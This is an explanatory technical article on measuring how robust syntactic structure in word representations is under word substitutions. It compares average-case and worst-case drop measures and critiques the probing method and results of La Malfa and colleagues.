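# Average-case and worst-case robustness measures for language representations, and whether they measure sensitivity or robustness

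## What are language representations, syntax probes and perturbations?

A language representation is the set of numbers a language model produces from a piece of text, usually one vector (a list of numbers) for each word. Syntax is the grammatical structure of a sentence, such as which noun is the subject of which verb. Nobody writes this structure into the vectors, so researchers test whether the vectors encode it by training a probe, a small model that takes them as input and predicts some grammatical fact about the sentence. They can then change a few words of the sentence (a perturbation) and measure how much worse the probe does. *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile* (La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska, 2023) combines probes and perturbations and concludes that the encoded syntax is brittle. How brittle it looks depends partly on whether one averages over many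 changes or searches for the most damaging one.

### Word vectors with and without context

Word2Vec (2013) and GloVe (2014) give every word in the vocabulary one fixed vector. Training gives similar vectors to words that appear near the same kinds of words, so "dog" ends up close to "puppy". The vectors are context-free, meaning that "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

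BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019) produce word vectors that depend on context. Both are transformers, networks that process a sentence in a stack of layers. Each layer updates every word's vector with information from the vectors of the other words, so "bank" gets a different vector in each sentence. Each layer yields its own set of vectors to probe. Today's large chatbots also use transformers, but in most of them a word's vector depends only on that word and the ones before it.

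This difference determines which vectors a perturbation can change. Replacing one word changes only that word's vector in Word2Vec. In BERT, it can change the vector of every word in the sentence, and in a left-to-right model, it can change the vectors of the replaced word and every word after it.

### Dependency trees

A dependency tree is one standard way to write down syntax. It links each word to the word on which it depends, up to a single root, usually the main verb. In "The dog chased a cat" the root is "chased". "Dog" and "cat" depend on it as subject and object, "The" depends on "dog", and "a" depends on "cat". That makes four links for five words. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them:

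| | The | dog | chased | a | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| **dog** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **chased** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **a** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **cat** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The matrix contains the whole tree except the direction of the links, because the pairs at distance 1 are the links. Distance in the tree can differ sharply from distance in the text. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a web article on the method described next, uses the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". "Chef" and "was" are one link apart in the tree, although five words separate them in the sentence. "Store" is next to "was" in the sentence but four links away in the tree.

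### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether the geometry of the word vectors encodes this whole matrix. A word vector has to carry much besides syntax, so they did not expect the raw distances between vectors to match the tree. Their probe is a single matrix $B$, a linear map that turns each word vector $h$ into a new vector $Bh$. The squared distance between two words after the map is

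$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2=\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^{\top}\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big).$$

Training looks for the $B$ that brings these squared distances as close as possible to the tree distances $d_T$, over all pairs of words in a collection of sentences with known trees:

$$\min_B\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{|s^{\ell}|^{2}}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_{T^{\ell}}(w_i^{\ell},w_j^{\ell})-d_B(h_i^{\ell},h_j^{\ell})^2\Big|$$

Here $\ell$ runs over sentences, $w_i$ and $w_j$ are words, and $|s^{\ell}|$ is the length of the sentence. Dividing by the squared length stops long sentences, which have many more pairs of words, from dominating the sum. Training adjusts only $B$ and leaves the language model frozen.

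Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because that worked better in practice, but there is also a geometrical reason. Suppose each link of a tree has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and crossing a link means moving one unit in that direction. By Pythagoras, two words three links apart are then at distance $\sqrt{3}$, so their squared distance is 3, the number of links. Unsquared distances cannot reproduce a branching tree exactly, because a word with three neighbours would have to lie halfway between every two of them, which is impossible.

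To get a tree for a new sentence, one computes the squared distance between every pair of words and takes the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total length. Prim's algorithm finds this tree by starting from one word and repeatedly adding the unconnected word nearest to any word already in the tree.

### Scores and results

The usual score is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the share of the true tree's links that the predicted tree contains. Suppose a probe predicts the chain The–dog–chased–a–cat for the example sentence. The chain contains three of the four true links (The–dog, dog–chased and a–cat) but not chased–cat, so the UUAS is 0.75.

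That is a high score for a "tree" that just follows word order, so a UUAS needs a baseline. On newspaper text from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of sentences with annotated syntax, Hewitt and Manning found that such chains recover 48.9% of the links. A recurrent network with random, untrained weights reached 59.8%. The best layer of BERT-large, the bigger version of BERT, reached 82.5%, so training has to explain only the 23 points or so above the random network. Allowing $Bh$ more than 64 or 128 dimensions brought no further gain, so the probe needed only a small part of the vector space.

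Context-free vectors did worst, at 26.8%, because a structural probe computes the distance between two words from their two vectors alone. With context-free vectors, the distance between "The" and "dog" is therefore the same in every sentence, but it should be 1 in "The dog chased a cat" and 3 in "The cat chased a dog". A probe that reads all the vectors of a sentence together and in order does not have this restriction, so context-free vectors can score much better under it.

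UUAS also averages over very different kinds of link. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) breaks the score down by grammatical relation in five models, from BERT to the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. Recovery was best for relations that use a small set of fixed words, such as the auxiliary of a passive verb, and worst for links between clauses. It also fell steeply as the distance between the linked words grew by a few positions. Two sets of sentences can therefore differ in UUAS simply because one has more long-range links.

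Two further scores use the distances directly. The same-distance ratio is the share of word pairs for which the predicted distance is exactly right. The chain above gets four of ten pairs right, a ratio of 0.4. The Spearman correlation compares only the ranking of the distances, from nearest pair to farthest, and equals 1 when the two rankings agree perfectly. Over the same ten pairs the chain scores about 0.72. (Hewitt and Manning compute it word by word and then average.)

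So the same wrong tree looks fairly good on two scores and poor on the third. Spearman correlation is the least affected by errors in the distances. Doubling every distance in a correct prediction would leave it at 1 but reduce the same-distance ratio to 0. La Malfa and colleagues argue that this kind of insensitivity makes it a bad guide to robustness. In their example, the tree of a four-word sentence changes substantially, but the correlation between the old and new distances is still 0.65. In their experiments, perturbations shifted the predicted distances by amounts that varied from word to word, but the correlation stayed high.

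Their tests add three tasks to tree reconstruction:

- Part-of-speech tagging asks for the grammatical class of each word (determiner, noun, past-tense verb, determiner, noun in the example). The score is accuracy.
- Root identification asks for the word at the top of the tree, here "chased", and accuracy is again the score.
- Tree-depth estimation asks how many links separate the root from the deepest word, here 2. La Malfa and colleagues score it by exact matches and by Spearman correlation, which gives credit for near misses.

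Finding the root or the depth means predicting one fact per sentence, so both are easier than recovering every link.

### What a probe cannot show

A probe's high score may come from its own learning rather than from the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, the same one in every sentence, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising the tags. On vectors from ELMo, a context-dependent model older than BERT, a probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% on real tags and 92.8% on random ones, while a linear probe reached 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between real and random scores selectivity. It is 4.5 points for the probe with a hidden layer and 26 for the linear probe. For dependency links, the probe with a hidden layer did slightly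 better on the random task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

This favours linear probes, but not decisively. The more flexible probes predicted real dependency links more accurately, which Hewitt and Liang take as a sign that the representations contain some syntactic information in a form that simple probes miss.

A model may not use information that its vectors clearly contain. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of the models with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the training sentences had mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors used at the start of training.

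In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted information from BERT's vectors to test whether BERT uses it to predict words. A probe could tell where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, yet deleting that information left word-prediction accuracy unchanged at about 94%. Deleting detailed part-of-speech information cut word-prediction accuracy to 12%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 56%, so BERT seems to use parts of speech. The evidence that it uses dependency labels is weaker. Deleting that information cut accuracy to 7%, but it removed 738 of the vector's 768 dimensions, and a random deletion of the same size cut accuracy to 12%.

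Whether a model uses the information it encodes can also depend on the layer. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) found information about relative clauses in every layer of BERT, but editing that information changed the model's verb-agreement errors in the expected way only in the middle layers.

For syntax, probe scores seem only weakly linked to behaviour. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) probed 32 openly available models and tested whether each assigned a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Across models, probe scores did not significantly predict overall success on that test. They also looked at hard cases that depend on a single syntactic link, such as the one between subject and verb. The probe's success in finding the link matched the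 model's success in choosing the right sentence only 40 to 60% of the time. A fall in a probe's score is therefore evidence that syntax is harder to read from the vectors, but the model's grammar may not have worsened by the same amount.

### Perturbations

Here, a perturbation is a copy of a sentence with some words replaced. The budget τ is the maximum number of replaced words. With τ = 1, "The dog chased a cat" can become "The hound chased a cat". With τ = 2, it can also become "The hound pursued a cat".

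A perturbation is a fair test only if we still know the correct answer afterwards. For syntax, the answer is the tree, so the meaning can change. "The dog chased a car" has the same tree as the original, so a probe that recovers the tree correctly should give the same output for both. Such a replacement is a syntax-preserving perturbation. For a task such as judging whether a film review is favourable, the replacement could change the grammar but would have to preserve the review's verdict.

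Replacing one noun with another can change a sentence's syntax tree. In "She ate pasta with cheese", the phrase "with cheese" describes the pasta, so "cheese" links to "pasta". If "gusto" replaces "cheese", the phrase describes the eating, so "gusto" links to "ate". A researcher who still uses the original tree as the answer key will then mark a correct parse as an error.

Even when the tree stays the same, a drop in the probe's score may also not mean that the representation got worse. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) probed small transformers on a statistical task for which one can calculate the best score attainable from the input. When the data changed, the share of variation that the probe could predict fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best attainable score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. Before the change, the probe recovered 78% of the range between what simple features of the input already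 predict and the best attainable score. After the change, it recovered 82%. Word replacement may have a similar effect, because an odd synonym can leave the tree intact and still give any reader, human or machine, fewer clues to it.

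## How are the average-case and worst-case measures computed?

Both measures start from the drop for one sentence and one perturbation. Let $s$ be the original sentence, $s'$ its perturbed version and $t$ the correct tree. Write $\psi$ for the language model, $f$ for the probe and $\mathcal{L}$ for a score such as UUAS. The drop is

$$\Delta(s,s')=\mathcal{L}\big(f(\psi(s)),t\big)-\mathcal{L}\big(f(\psi(s')),t\big).$$

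Suppose the probe recovers all four links of "The dog chased a cat" but only three in "The hound chased a cat". The UUAS falls from 1 to 0.75, a drop of 0.25. If the probe instead found three links in the original and all four after the replacement, the drop would be −0.25.

A drop in score is hard to interpret without the starting score, because a probe that recovers 30% of the links cannot lose more than 0.3. The starting score also matters for image classifiers. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) tested them on photographs with added noise, blur or snow. Newer networks made far fewer errors on these images than the older AlexNet, but the corruptions raised the error rates of both by about the same amount. The newer networks were more accurate on corrupted images mainly because they were more accurate on all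 images.

Now take $n$ sentences with $k$ perturbations each, and write $\Delta_{ij}$ for the drop of sentence $i$ under its perturbation $j$. The average-case drop and the average worst-case drop are

$$D_{\text{avg}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Delta_{ij},\qquad D_{\text{worst}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{1\le j\le k}\Delta_{ij}.$$

The first formula averages the drops for each sentence and the second keeps the largest, but both then average over sentences. $D_{\text{worst}}$ therefore measures the effect of the worst perturbation on a typical sentence, and gives little information about the worst sentence. If one sentence in a hundred loses its whole tree and the others lose nothing, $D_{\text{worst}}$ is only 0.01. A value of 0.4 could mean that every sentence loses 0.4, or that 40 sentences in a hundred lose their whole trees and the rest lose nothing.

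A guarantee for every sentence needs a maximum over sentences as well. La Malfa and colleagues use one in their definition of an ε-robust representation, which requires the distance between the original and perturbed vectors to stay below ε for every pair of sentences. However, they estimate this distance by finding the largest distance for each sentence and then averaging over sentences, so the result can be below ε even if some pairs are above it.

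### Two representations with the same average

Take a sentence of eleven words, whose tree has ten links, and four perturbations of it. Two representations, A and B, lose the following amounts of UUAS:

| | Perturbation 1 | Perturbation 2 | Perturbation 3 | Perturbation 4 | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

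With A, every replacement loses one link. If other sentences show the same pattern, changing any word makes syntax slightly harder to read from the vectors. With B, three replacements lose none and the fourth loses four. That suggests a problem with a particular word, perhaps a verb that several other words depend on and whose synonym was rare in the model's training data.

B's pattern could also come from a faulty test, if the fourth replacement changed the true tree, as replacing "cheese" with "gusto" does. This mistake would add 0.4 to the sentence's worst-case drop but only 0.1 to its average-case drop.

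The average-case drop can never exceed the average worst-case drop. No drop of sentence $i$ is larger than that sentence's largest drop, so

$$\frac1k\sum_{j}\Delta_{ij}\;\le\;\max_j\Delta_{ij}\quad\text{for every } i,$$

and averaging both sides over $i$ gives $D_{\text{avg}}\le D_{\text{worst}}$. If no drop is negative, there is an upper limit too. The largest drop of a sentence is at most the sum of its drops, which is $k$ times their mean, so $D_{\text{worst}}\le k\,D_{\text{avg}}$. A and B are the two extremes for $k=4$. The ratio is 1 when the damage is spread evenly and 4 when one perturbation does all of it.

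The average also depends on how often the sampling procedure picks each perturbation. If it picked B's harmful replacement once in 40 draws instead of once in four, the average-case drop would fall to 0.01. The worst-case drop would stay at 0.4, as long as the harmful replacement was tested.

The two measures can also rank real models differently. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, tested chatbots on user requests, each in its original wording and ten paraphrases. The score was an estimate, made by GPT-4 Turbo, of how often a chatbot's answer beats GPT-4 Turbo's own. They took the average and the lowest score over the eleven wordings of each request, and then averaged each over requests. Subtracting these from the score on the original wording gives the drops, in percentage points:

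| Model | Original score | Average score | Worst score | Average-case drop | Average worst-case drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 25.6 | 19.5 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 20.2 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 27.5 | 24.0 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 22.7 |
| Gemma-1.1-7b-it | 29.6 | 31.0 | 8.7 | −1.5 | 20.8 |

The larger Llama model has a smaller average-case drop than the smaller one but a larger average worst-case drop. These differences are only two or three points, so another set of requests might reverse them. Gemma did slightly better on average when all the wordings counted, but its score dropped by an average of 21 points with the worst wording of each request.

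Other measures fall between the mean and the maximum. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) discusses several for training image classifiers, and the same formulas work for drops. One raises each drop to a power $q$, averages the results and takes the $q$-th root. With $q=1$ this is the mean, and as $q$ grows it approaches the maximum. With $q=2$, A still gets 0.1 and B gets 0.2.

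Robey and colleagues propose a measure that ignores a fixed share of the perturbations, the most harmful ones, and takes the largest drop among the rest. If the share is 30%, the measure can ignore one perturbation in four, which gives A a score of 0.1 and B a score of 0. B is as good as A on the average, worse on the maximum and better on this measure. Which representation is more robust depends on how much an occasional large failure matters.

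### The procedure line by line

La Malfa and colleagues give their method for the average worst-case drop as a short algorithm. It needs a language model, a trained probe and score for each task, a function that replaces words, the budget τ and the number of tries $k$. For each task, it works as follows:

1. Set the running total to zero and load the test sentences.
2. Take a sentence and set its worst drop so far, $d$, to zero.
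3. Replace τ words to get a perturbed sentence.
4. Run both sentences through the language model to get their vectors.
5. Apply the probe to both sets of vectors and compute the drop.
6. If the drop is larger than $d$, make it the new $d$.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the sentence has had $k$ perturbations, then add $d$ to the total.
8. After the last sentence, divide the total by the number of sentences.

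Suppose $k=3$ and the drops for one sentence are 0.25, −0.25 and 0.5. Then $d$ goes from 0 to 0.25, stays there, and rises to 0.5, so the sentence adds 0.5 to the total. The average-case version would add the mean of the three drops, about 0.17. The code that La Malfa and colleagues released has an option for choosing between the two.

The paper describes step 5 in two ways. The algorithm compares the probe's output for the original sentence with its output for the perturbed one, without using the correct tree. The description of the experiments compares the two scores, which gives the drop defined above. The two versions differ when the probe's first tree was wrong, because a perturbation that leads the probe to the right tree changes its output without lowering its score.

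Starting $d$ at zero has a side effect: a sentence can never contribute a negative amount. If all its perturbations raise the score, it counts as zero. What the algorithm computes is therefore

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\Delta_{i1},\dots,\Delta_{ik}\big),$$

which equals $D_{\text{worst}}$ unless some sentence improves under every perturbation. The zero has the same effect as adding the unchanged sentence to the list of perturbations, since its drop is zero by definition. Cao and colleagues do this openly by counting the original wording among their eleven.

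When $k=1$, $D_{\text{avg}}$ and $D_{\text{worst}}$ are identical, because the mean and the maximum of a single number are both that number. The algorithm's figure can still be higher, since it replaces negative drops with zero.

This difference can be large in root identification, where the probe either finds the root of a sentence or misses it. Suppose it finds the root in 80 of 100 sentences. After one replacement in each, it loses 20 of those roots but finds 15 that it had missed. The average-case drop is 0.05, because the gains cancel most of the losses. The algorithm counts only the losses and gives 0.20. The two figures are close only if perturbations rarely improve the probe's result.

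In chatbots, gains and losses from rewording largely cancel. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, each asked in several equivalent wordings. Rewording typically changed overall accuracy by 0 to 5 percentage points. But on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the grade of GPT-3.5's answer (correct, incorrect or not attempted) changed with the wording for 39.8% of the questions, while its share of correct answers fell only from 9.1% to 7.1%.

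Faghih and colleagues also use two measures that match these formulas, with accuracy in place of drops. Their average paraphrase accuracy is the share of wordings that a model answers correctly, averaged over questions. Their "reliable capability" is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in every wording. If right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, a question's lowest score is 1 only when the model answers every wording correctly, so reliable capability is the worst-case score for each question, averaged over questions.

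La Malfa and colleagues report some slightly negative drops, such as −0.0062 for one layer of RoBERTa, although the algorithm cannot produce negative drops. All the negative values are for the Spearman correlation for tree depth. Each sentence has only one depth, so this correlation requires a set of sentences, and one cannot compute it for each sentence and keep the largest drop. They probably computed it over the whole set before and after the perturbations, which would explain the negative values.

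For part-of-speech tagging, La Malfa and colleagues report the drop as a number of words instead of a share of the sentence. Long sentences therefore have more influence on the average, since the drop can reach 20 for a 20-word sentence but only five for a five-word sentence. A drop in UUAS can never exceed 1, whatever the sentence's length.

The algorithm finds the worst of $k$ perturbations, which may not be the worst possible. If each word of a 20-word sentence has five synonyms, there are 100 ways to replace one word and 4,750 ways to replace two, so La Malfa and colleagues call their result approximate. Drawing more perturbations from the same procedure makes the average more precise without biasing it, but it can raise the maximum and never lower it. Worst-case figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same $k$.

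### One perturbation for each sentence or one for all

So far, each sentence has had its own worst perturbation. One can also look for the single type of perturbation that does the most damage across the whole dataset. Here are made-up drops for three sentences and three types of replacement:

| | Replace the subject | Replace the verb | Replace the object | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sentence 1** | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
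| **Sentence 2** | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **Sentence 3** | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **Mean** | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.40 |

The average over all nine drops is 0.2. Replacing the verb is the most damaging type, with a mean drop of 0.3. Choosing the worst type separately for each sentence gives 0.4. For any table of this kind, with $p$ standing for the type of perturbation,

$$\max_p\frac1n\sum_{i}\Delta_{ip}\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i}\max_p\Delta_{ip}.$$

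The left side uses the same perturbation type for every sentence, while the right side uses each sentence's own worst type, which causes at least as large a drop. The two sides are equal only if the same type is worst, or tied for worst, in every sentence. Averaging over perturbations first or over sentences first gives the same average-case drop.

Researchers write "worst case" both ways. Hendrycks and Dietterich contrast average-case and worst-case accuracy with these two formulas:

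$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\;\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big).$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label and $f$ the classifier. On the left, $c$ is a corruption such as blur or snow, and the formula averages the classifier's accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how common each one is. On the right, $\delta$ is a change to the pixels of size less than $b$, and the formula takes the lowest accuracy that any such change can cause. (A measure of the drop in accuracy would take the maximum instead.) Because the minimum is outside the probability, the formula, read literally, applies the same $\delta$ to every image.

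Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the maximum inside the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

$L$ is the classifier's loss, which is large when the classifier gets an image wrong, $\theta$ is the classifier's parameters, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes. An attacker can now pick a different change $\delta$ for each image. This is the usual meaning of an adversarial attack, and it has the same form as the average worst-case drop.

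The difference can be large in practice. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) used Mądry and colleagues' method to train a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and 86.1% under a universal perturbation, a single pattern of pixel changes added to every image. Mądry and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 network classified only 46% correctly under an attack that chose a perturbation for each image. The two tests were not identical, but most of the gap probably comes from the attacker's freedom to tailor the perturbation to each image.

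Tests of chatbots also use both orders. *State of What Art?* (2024) tries about 175 instruction templates per task, averages each template's results over all the task's examples, and then compares models by their best template. Cao and colleagues object that the best instruction may vary from one example to the next, so they choose the best and worst wording for each request before averaging.

La Malfa and colleagues choose the worst perturbation for each sentence separately. With synonyms there is hardly any alternative, because replacing "dog" with "hound" is possible only in sentences that contain the word "dog". Choosing one worst perturbation for the whole dataset requires broader types, such as replacing the subject or the verb. This gives a lower figure than choosing for each sentence, but it identifies the type of replacement that does the most damage overall. In the table above,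 that type is replacing the verb, although it is the worst choice for only one of the three sentences.

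## What did the main test of syntactic representations find?

La Malfa and colleagues tested representations from Word2Vec, GloVe, BERT and RoBERTa. Replacing one or two words made their probes much less accurate with all four. They concluded that all four encode syntax in a brittle way, whether or not the vectors depend on context. However, several details suggest that much of the drop in accuracy comes from the probes rather than the vectors. The figures also differ widely between the paper's 2022 and 2023 versions.

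### Sentences and probes

The sentences come from six English collections with annotated dependency trees, including TED talks and EWT, a collection of web text. La Malfa and colleagues cut long sentences to 20 words and padded short ones with blanks so that every input had the same size. They kept the language models frozen and trained a separate probe for each of the four tasks (tree reconstruction, part-of-speech tagging, root identification and tree-depth estimation). The 2022 version covers 864 combinations of six collections, four tasks, six sets of vectors (two layers each for BERT and RoBERTa), two ways of replacing words and three budgets.

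Their probes each have three fully connected layers and about 10 million parameters, while Hewitt and Manning's structural probe has about 131,000 parameters when it maps BERT-large's vectors to 128 dimensions. The structural probe takes two word vectors at a time, but the fully connected probes take the whole sentence at once, so changing one word's vector can alter the prediction for every other word.

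This probably explains why GloVe did so well on unaltered sentences. In the 2022 version, BERT scored best, with about 0.7 for tree reconstruction and 0.8 for tagging. RoBERTa scored slightly lower, GloVe was only a little behind RoBERTa, and Word2Vec came last. Under Hewitt and Manning's probe, context-free vectors had scored far below everything else.

A context-free vector encodes only what sort of word it represents, so the probe has to infer the tree from the sequence of words. With GloVe and Word2Vec, the experiment therefore tests the robustness of a small parser that takes word vectors as input. It is debatable whether that counts as testing the syntax "in" the vectors.

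### Three ways to replace words

The main method, coPOS, replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets with the same meaning. Each set contains a single part of speech, so a replacement has the same part of speech as the original word. La Malfa and colleagues treat this as a guarantee that the syntax tree stays the same, but the tree can change, as "cheese" and "gusto" showed.

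The second method, coCO, hides a word and uses a language model to generate a replacement that fits the context. The 2022 version used BERT, and the 2023 version used GPT-2, an early left-to-right model. Using BERT is a drawback when BERT is also being tested, because the replacements are words to which it assigns a high probability in that position. The third method, a baseline, replaces words with random ones.

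La Malfa and colleagues checked how well each replacement method preserves syntax by running an existing parser, Stanza, on sentences before and after replacing two words. Stanza's trees hardly changed with coPOS replacements. They changed noticeably with random words and apparently also with coCO, though the coCO result is unclear because the caption lists coPOS twice and omits coCO.

Stanza could make the same mistake on both versions of a sentence, so this does not prove that the true trees stayed the same. But it shows that a parser can still find nearly the same tree after a coPOS replacement. The perturbed sentences must therefore contain most of the clues that the originals did, so a lack of clues cannot explain a large drop in the probe's score.

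### The drops with two replaced words

In the 2023 version, replacing two words with synonyms lowered UUAS by 0.24 for GloVe, 0.11 for Word2Vec and 0.16 for the last layer of BERT. Replacing two words with random ones gave these drops, averaged over the six collections:

| Representation | UUAS | Correctly tagged words | Root accuracy | Depth accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.28 | 6.6 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
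| Word2Vec | 0.14 | 6.9 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| BERT, last layer | 0.18 | 3.1 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| BERT, fifth from last | 0.26 | 3.3 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| BERT, ninth from last | 0.28 | 3.7 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| RoBERTa, last layer | 0.20 | 4.2 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| RoBERTa, fifth from last | 0.23 | 3.1 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| RoBERTa, ninth from last | 0.24 | 3.6 | 0.56 | 0.35 |

La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the context-free representations are about as brittle as the context-dependent ones. They attribute BERT's higher starting scores to the fact that it captures "high-order linguistic structures" better, and argue that these structures break under small changes. They think this makes the representations unsuitable for text that differs from the training data.

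"Equally brittle" fairly describes the results for root identification and tree depth, but not for the other two tasks. GloVe loses twice as much UUAS as Word2Vec and about twice as many correct tags as BERT. It also loses about twice as many tags as BERT when synonyms replace the words. No representation has the smallest drop on every task. Word2Vec loses the least UUAS, BERT and RoBERTa lose the fewest tags, and GloVe loses the least accuracy on roots and depth.

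These are all absolute drops, and Word2Vec's UUAS may have dropped only slightly because it started low. A drop of 0.14 would be almost half of a starting score of 0.3 but only a fifth of 0.7. Comparing relative drops requires the starting scores, which La Malfa and colleagues present mostly in bar charts.

The discussion in the 2022 version mixes relative and absolute drops. It gives a fall in UUAS of "more than 50%" and a fall in the same-distance ratio of around 20 to 30%. The largest average drop in UUAS in that version is 0.49 (for RoBERTa's layer 5 under coCO), so the first figure must be relative. For BERT under coPOS, for example, a drop of 0.45 from 0.7 is 64%. The second figure matches the absolute drops in the same-distance ratio, which run from 0.19 to 0.28 in the main test, with one synonym per sentence. Comparing the two figures makes UUAS seem to fall at least twice as much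 as the same-distance ratio, but in absolute terms it falls 1.3 to 1.7 times as much.

The largest drops in UUAS and the same-distance ratio came on EWT, where the probes had scored highest before perturbation. La Malfa and colleagues infer from this that robust syntax may be at odds with good performance. But if perturbation pushes every probe down to a similar low score, the one that started highest will fall furthest even without such a trade-off.

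### Synonyms and random words

Substituting random words lowered UUAS only slightly more than substituting synonyms. The drops were 0.179 with random words and 0.161 with synonyms for BERT's last layer, 0.28 and 0.24 for GloVe, and 0.14 and 0.11 for Word2Vec. These differences are small compared with the variation between collections, which has a standard deviation of 0.08 for BERT's last layer with random words.

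This is odd if the drop measures how well the vectors represent syntax. Random words change Stanza's parse trees, while synonyms barely do, so random words should cause a clearly larger drop. The vectors may be so brittle that a synonym is already as bad as a random word. Another possible explanation is that any unfamiliar vector causes the probe to make errors, whatever the new word does to the syntax.

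The effect of the budget supports the second explanation. In the 2022 version, La Malfa and colleagues used budgets of one, five and ten words. Larger budgets moved the vectors further from the originals but lowered the probe's score only a little more. Replacing ten words in a sentence of at most 20 changes at least half of it, so if the drop tracked lost information about syntax, it should be much larger than when one word is replaced. More probably, a single replacement already brings the probe close to the lowest score it is likely to get. If so, the measure cannot distinguish mild perturbations from drastic ones, and the size of the drop depends mainly on the probe's original score.

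BERT's lowest UUAS after one replacement was about 0.25, down from about 0.7. This is above chance, since a random tree over 20 words would contain only about 10% of the true links, although La Malfa and colleagues describe such results as random guessing. But it is well below the 48.9% of links recovered in Hewitt and Manning's newspaper text by linking each word to the next. A parser with no information about one word could still use word order to link the rest. The probe did worse than that, so the new vector seems to have worsened its predictions for words that had not changed.

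### One changed word and eight lost tags

Part-of-speech tagging gives the clearest evidence about the probes. In the 2022 version La Malfa and colleagues ran every test with two kinds. The linear probes have no non-linear step between their layers, so the three layers amount to a single large matrix. The others apply a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero, between the layers, which lets them learn more complicated rules. Replacing one word with a synonym gave these drops:

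| Representation | UUAS, linear probe | UUAS, ReLU probe | Tags lost, linear probe | Tags lost, ReLU probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.36 | 0.30 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Word2Vec | 0.24 | 0.14 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| BERT, layer 5 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| BERT, layer 9 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| RoBERTa, layer 5 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| RoBERTa, layer 9 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 8.2 | 1.5 |

With GloVe, a synonym changes only one vector. A tagger that read each word's vector separately could therefore lose at most one correct tag, but this probe lost eight. At least seven of those eight losses must therefore come from the probe, or from a fault in the evaluation. (A synonym made up of two words, for example, could shift every later word by one position, so that the code compares each with its neighbour's tag.)

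The probe's size may be part of the reason. To tag one word, it has weights for the vectors at all 20 positions, though most of those vectors are of little use for that word. Training on a modest number of sentences will not reliably reduce the unneeded weights to zero. These weights do little harm when the inputs resemble the training data, but they can let an unusual vector at one position change the tags at all the others.

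The same argument does not work for BERT, because one replacement can change every vector in the sentence. Comparing the two kinds of probe is more informative here. BERT's loss at layer 5 was eight tags with the linear probe and less than one with the other. Both probes were tested on the same vectors, and probably on the same perturbations, since La Malfa and colleagues list identical distances between original and perturbed vectors for the two sets of tests. If the perturbations were the same, BERT's vectors still contained the parts of speech after the replacement, and the linear probe failed to recover them.

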